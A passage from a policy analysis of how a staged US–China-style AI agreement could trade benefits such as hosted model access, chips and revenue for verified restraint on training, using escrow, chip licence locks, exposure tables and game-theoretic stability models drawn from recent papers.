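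The recipient's risk depends on who signs the renewals. If the provider alone signs them, it can block the chips whenever it likes, as it can with frozen funds. Aarne and Petrie point out that even a hidden flaw in the licence system could let one group of states restrict another's chips. They suggest that the two sides design the device together, or that each side supply one of two security processors, with the device locking if the two disagree. The second option would guard against secret access, but it seems to let either side stop the chips by making its own processor disagree. The parties could reduce this danger by letting any two of three custodians renew a licence, as with payments from an escrow account.

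Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Governments would also need to register existing chips that lack the lock, since a state with many of them could ignore the licences.

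No government could rely on such a system yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. That may be soon enough for the later stages of a long agreement, but a government that signed today would be committing to rely on a system that nobody has shown can withstand attack by a determined state.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

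Model weights are a computer file, so a recipient can make a perfect copy and store it on a disk that no inspector knows about. Handing over the original later, or deleting it in front of witnesses, would not show that no copies remained. The provider can't switch the model off, because it runs on the recipient's own chips, and the recipient can train it further to remove the provider's safeguards. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat wide distribution of weights as practically impossible to reverse, even if the model is later found to be dangerous.

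Escrow protects the provider only until the model weights are released. A custodian could hold the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, while the recipient carried out the agreed restraint. Once the recipient had the weights, it could keep using them even if it resumed training large models. The provider could limit its loss by releasing only an older model, but that model would be worth less to the recipient.

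The provider might instead keep the weights encrypted inside a data centre in the recipient's country, on chips that would run the model without revealing it. The recipient would get a faster and more private service than it could get from abroad, and the provider could still cut off access. But the security would have to be nearly perfect. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and testing one device in a thousand would miss a single sabotaged device 99.9 per cent of the time.

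## Ordering the steps of an AI agreement

Two recent papers come closest to a plan for a staged AI agreement. One describes stages leading up to a treaty and the other how a treaty might end, but neither ties benefits to particular steps.

### The closest existing designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². An appendix outlines six stages for the agreement.

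| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declare limits on how they use AI, such as no first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips |
| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems; give notice of large training runs; pool some resources |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits on training and research; test ways of checking how chips are used |
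| 4 | Put the whole agreement into force |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe |
| 6 | Build it, using what they have learned |

The paper calls this a hypothetical scenario and gives no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Governments could exchange reports for years without accepting a limit, much as the Six-Party Talks left North Korea's weapons to an unspecified later phase. Almost all the restraint comes at once in stage four, while the pooled resources in stage two would let countries share in AI advances without running full programmes of their own. The paper suggests that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join, but it doesn't say what a country must do to receive either.

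Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts with the restraint already in place and asks when governments should relax it. Governments would cap the computing power used to train a model and raise it one step each time they met a "relaxation condition". Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation proposes the conditions. If governments can't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

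A higher cap is itself a benefit to a state that wants to build better AI. Finke's plan is therefore back-loaded, and the state would accept the limit before anyone had written the release condition. A fixed end date is easier to check, but it raises the last-round problem again. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the final months preparing to race.

The two papers also differ on how a state could leave the agreement. Finke would require four months' notice, because the quickest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members might need to respond to a rival outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

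As of December 2026, the United States and China do not appear to have signed any deal that trades AI benefits for restraint. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue would cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to the Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

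According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and neither government had explained how it would work in practice. The agreement set a shared limit and offered no benefit in return.

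Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington could later offer to relax those rules as an inducement, but the offer may lose value if it waits. Bessent said China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

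### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. In it, the provider leads in AI, and the recipient has several large data centres and could train advanced models of its own.

| Round | Provider's step | Recipient's step | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives hosted access to its current models | Declares its AI chips and data centres | Customs and satellite records fit the declaration; usage logs show that the access works |
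| 2 | Pays for power supplies and network connections | Lets inspectors count the chips and install cameras | The count matches the declaration; inspectors can reach a suspicious site within 24 hours; suppliers confirm payment |
| 3 | Adds newer hosted models and a first share of AI revenue | Stops training runs above an agreed limit | Inspectors account for an agreed share of the chips' time and find no banned run; the recipient can spend the money |
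| 4 | Provides computing time at a data centre in a third country | Moves a quarter of its chips to that country | Serial numbers match; the host delivers the computing time |
| 5 | Ships chips that stop working unless custodians renew their licences every 90 days | Puts its other large clusters under the same licences | Tests on random chips find the locks intact; custodians renew both sides' licences on time |
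| 6 | Releases the weights of an older model and pays a lump sum | Destroys its remaining unlicensed chips | Inspectors watch the destruction; the recipient confirms that it has the weights and the money |

The 24-hour rule comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each round also requires evidence that the provider has delivered the benefit, because a benefit can be released without reaching the recipient, as happened with Iran.

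The next table shows each side's exposure after each round, using invented numbers. "Lost" is the value of everything a side has given up so far and could not recover. "Kept" is the value it would still have if the other side left and undid every step it could. Exposure is "lost" minus "kept", or zero if "kept" is larger.

| After round | Provider: lost | Provider: kept | Provider's exposure | Recipient: lost | Recipient: kept | Recipient's exposure |
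|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 19 | 0 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| 6 | 42 | 47 | 0 | 41 | 46 | 0 |

The recipient is slightly exposed after round one because it can't take back its declaration, while the provider can switch off the models. The provider is exposed after rounds two and three because it has paid for power lines and handed over money, and the recipient could expel the inspectors and resume training within hours.

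The risk then moves to the recipient. By the end of round five, a quarter of its chips are abroad and most of the rest need licences, but it could still lose most of its benefits if the provider left the agreement. Scheduling chips and irreversible transfers late therefore protects the provider largely at the recipient's expense. A recipient with a good alternative, as North Korea had at Hanoi, might refuse to start round four. The provider could pay 6 of the lump sum in round four instead of round six. This would cut the recipient's exposure after round five from 8 to 2, but raise the provider's from zero to 6.

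Exposure can be higher in the middle of a round. If the recipient destroyed all its remaining chips before receiving anything in round six, its exposure would reach 20. If the provider went first, the provider's exposure would reach 15. To limit this, the two sides could exchange batches of destroyed chips for instalments of the lump sum, and leave the key to the encrypted weights with a custodian until inspectors had seen the last batch. After round six, the recipient's incentive to comply has to come from continued hosted access and revenue payments.

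### When the temptation grows

In the worked example, the recipient's gain from skipping a given step stayed the same over time. In an AI agreement it could grow, because better chips and methods would let the recipient achieve more with a secret training run. Suppose defaulting gains the recipient 6 at the start and this doubles every four months, while the continuing value of the deal stays at 24. After *t* months, the recipient has reason to comply if

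6 × 2^(*t*/4) ≤ 24

The gain from defaulting reaches 12 after four months and 24 after eight. After that, it exceeds what the recipient would forfeit, so the deal no longer holds. If each round took three months, this would happen during round three, when the recipient was supposed to have stopped training large models.

The doubling time is an assumption. If the gain took six months to double, the deal would last a year. But the calculation still shows how much each remedy could help.

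| Change to the deal | Month until which it holds |
|---|---:|
| None | 8 |
| Continuing value raised once, from 24 to 48 | 12 |
| Rounds half as long, so that a default gains half as much | 12 |
| Inspectors stop three defaults in four before they pay off | 16 |
| Continuing value doubles every eight months | 16 |
| Continuing value doubles every four months | No limit |

Doubling the continuing value once gains only four months, and so does halving the length of the rounds. Halving the rounds three times would shorten a 90-day round to about 11 days, which might not give inspectors enough time to finish their work.

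Benefits that grow can remain an incentive for longer. A fixed yearly payment would soon be worth too little, but access to the provider's newest models, or a share of AI revenue, would become more valuable as the technology improved. Newer models could also make breaking the agreement more attractive, though, because they can assist AI research.

Better verification has to come early to be useful. By month eight, the recipient would rather default than accept stricter inspections. Negotiators should therefore settle the most intrusive checks at the start, while the recipient still has more to gain from the deal. In the Six-Party Talks, negotiators instead left sampling until North Korea had received much of its aid.

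*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, the shrinking time available to respond to a cheat. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

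As the time gets shorter, inspectors must search more intensively to deter cheating, which costs more. Both countries would rather race once monitoring costs more than they gain from the pause. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement. If the follower commits to the same safety research as the leader, the pause can last 25.5 months.

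All these values are illustrative, and the model assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Still, they suggest that long pauses need much better monitoring than short ones. Gan applies the test to Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years. None of the changes above would make the pause last that long.

In Gan's model, a country that cheats secretly at the start has about a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. A country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three, so a provider that could not survive one successful default would need far more monitoring than deterrence requires.

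The shrinking response time gives the provider another reason to hold back chips until late in the sequence. In Gan's account, the response time shrinks because computing power grows during the pause, and exported chips would make the recipient's computing power grow faster. A limit on each side's total stock of chips would presumably make the response time shrink more slowly.

### If the provider pulls ahead

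The provider can also lose its reason to stay in the deal. In the ten-round example, it spends 6 a round for restraint worth 10. If its lead grows so large that the recipient's restraint is worth only 5, it loses 1 each round after that and would do better to stop spending.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a more extreme version of this problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. Promises that require large sacrifices today may offer little assurance later, because a government with that much power could gain far more by breaking them. The officials who made the promises may also change their minds or leave office.

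For this reason, they doubt that a provider could prove its good intentions by spending money up front. An aggressive government would spend it too, since it would gain even more from keeping its rivals calm until it had the advantage. A deposit that the government would lose if it broke its promise, like Williamson's hostage, works better. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising options, but warn that they might have to be enormous and that governments have little experience with them.

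A commitment to keep paying benefits is less demanding than a commitment never to exploit overwhelming power. Suppose the four remaining rounds would cost the provider 24. If the provider no longer values the recipient's restraint, it saves 24 by leaving, so a deposit of 24 would be just enough to keep it in the deal.

The deposit also has to keep its value. A sum that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Shares in the provider's AI companies would be a better deposit, because they should rise in value as the provider's lead grows. The provider could also put some of its own data centres at stake. Scher and colleagues mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chip clusters, and moving important infrastructure to third countries that could seize it if its owner withdrew.

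These stakes would grow with the provider's lead, but whoever controls them could use them to blackmail the provider. Custodians could share control, as with an escrow account. Even then, a provider far enough ahead might get around the switch or build new data centres without one.

The provider could instead limit its own training. In Gan's mutual pause, the gap between the two countries stays fixed, so neither outgrows the agreement as long as both comply. The provider would then be sharing benefits and also giving up a possible lead, so it would probably want more restraint in return.

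### When a verified agreement is stable

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that two rival states could keep an AI agreement if each could quickly detect the other's cheating. Set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, *h* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *f* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race is worth zero, the same as a catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

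*V*(1 − *h*)*f* < 1

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe might be 10 per cent. With those values, the agreement is stable as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, the other state can start racing almost at once, so the cheater's chance of winning should stay much closer to 50 per cent.

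The result depends heavily on how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74 to about 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 rather than zero, the original 74 per cent limit falls to about 68 per cent.

A sudden decisive lead is a harder test. Suppose a secret breakthrough would give the first to cheat a 95 per cent chance of winning. With the other original values, cheating is then worth about 1.28, so the agreement fails unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 30 per cent. If the cheat is certain to win, that figure rises to one third. (The paper gives the threshold for this last case as 1/*V*, or two thirds, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/*V*.)

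Aarne and Petrie think this case is unlikely because, with nearly instant verification, a cheat would have to gain its decisive advantage within hours. Their argument depends on that speed, and many current methods rely on visits, interviews and informants, which could take weeks or months. A lead could also come from research that the agreement allows, in which case inspectors would have no violation to report.

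The speed of the response also affects the choice of safeguards. Chips could enforce the limits automatically, under rules that no state could change alone. But if one state found a way around them, its rival's chips would still be locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, since both sides can leave at once. The drawback is that both would have unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race. Automatic limits would be more useful if even a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

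In the model, the leading state might also refuse to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions to make up the difference. This would partly reverse the usual roles, with the weaker state offering the leader benefits in return for accepting limits.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

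A state can't build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can concentrate on the few plants that make them. AI has no single material as scarce. Advanced chips come closest, but hospitals, banks and universities use them too. Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies could afford.

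Better methods can also partly replace chips. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with the same number of calculations to become more capable over time, so a fixed limit would restrain the recipient less each year. The provider might then ask for a lower limit, and the recipient could reasonably ask for another benefit in return.

Uranium remains usable for decades, while chips soon fall behind newer ones. A chip shipment that arrives a year late could therefore be worth much less than the provider promised, even if every chip works. The schedule would have to specify computing power relative to the best chips available at the time of delivery, rather than a number of chips.

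Governments controlled the nuclear programmes in the earlier cases, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that promised hosted access would have to buy it from a company or compel one to provide it. Finke warns that companies might try to meet a condition for relaxing the limits without reducing the danger. A recipient may also see no difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers viewed the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

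Finally, unlike fuel oil, almost any useful AI system can help with research that has military uses. Patell and Guest point out that even a system that refused to design weapons could make discoveries that later contribute to them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that would let people keep using existing models, which it treats as not catastrophically dangerous, but would require monitoring if more dangerous models were built. If negotiations started after such models were built, the provider could no longer safely offer hosted access in round one and leave inspections for round two.
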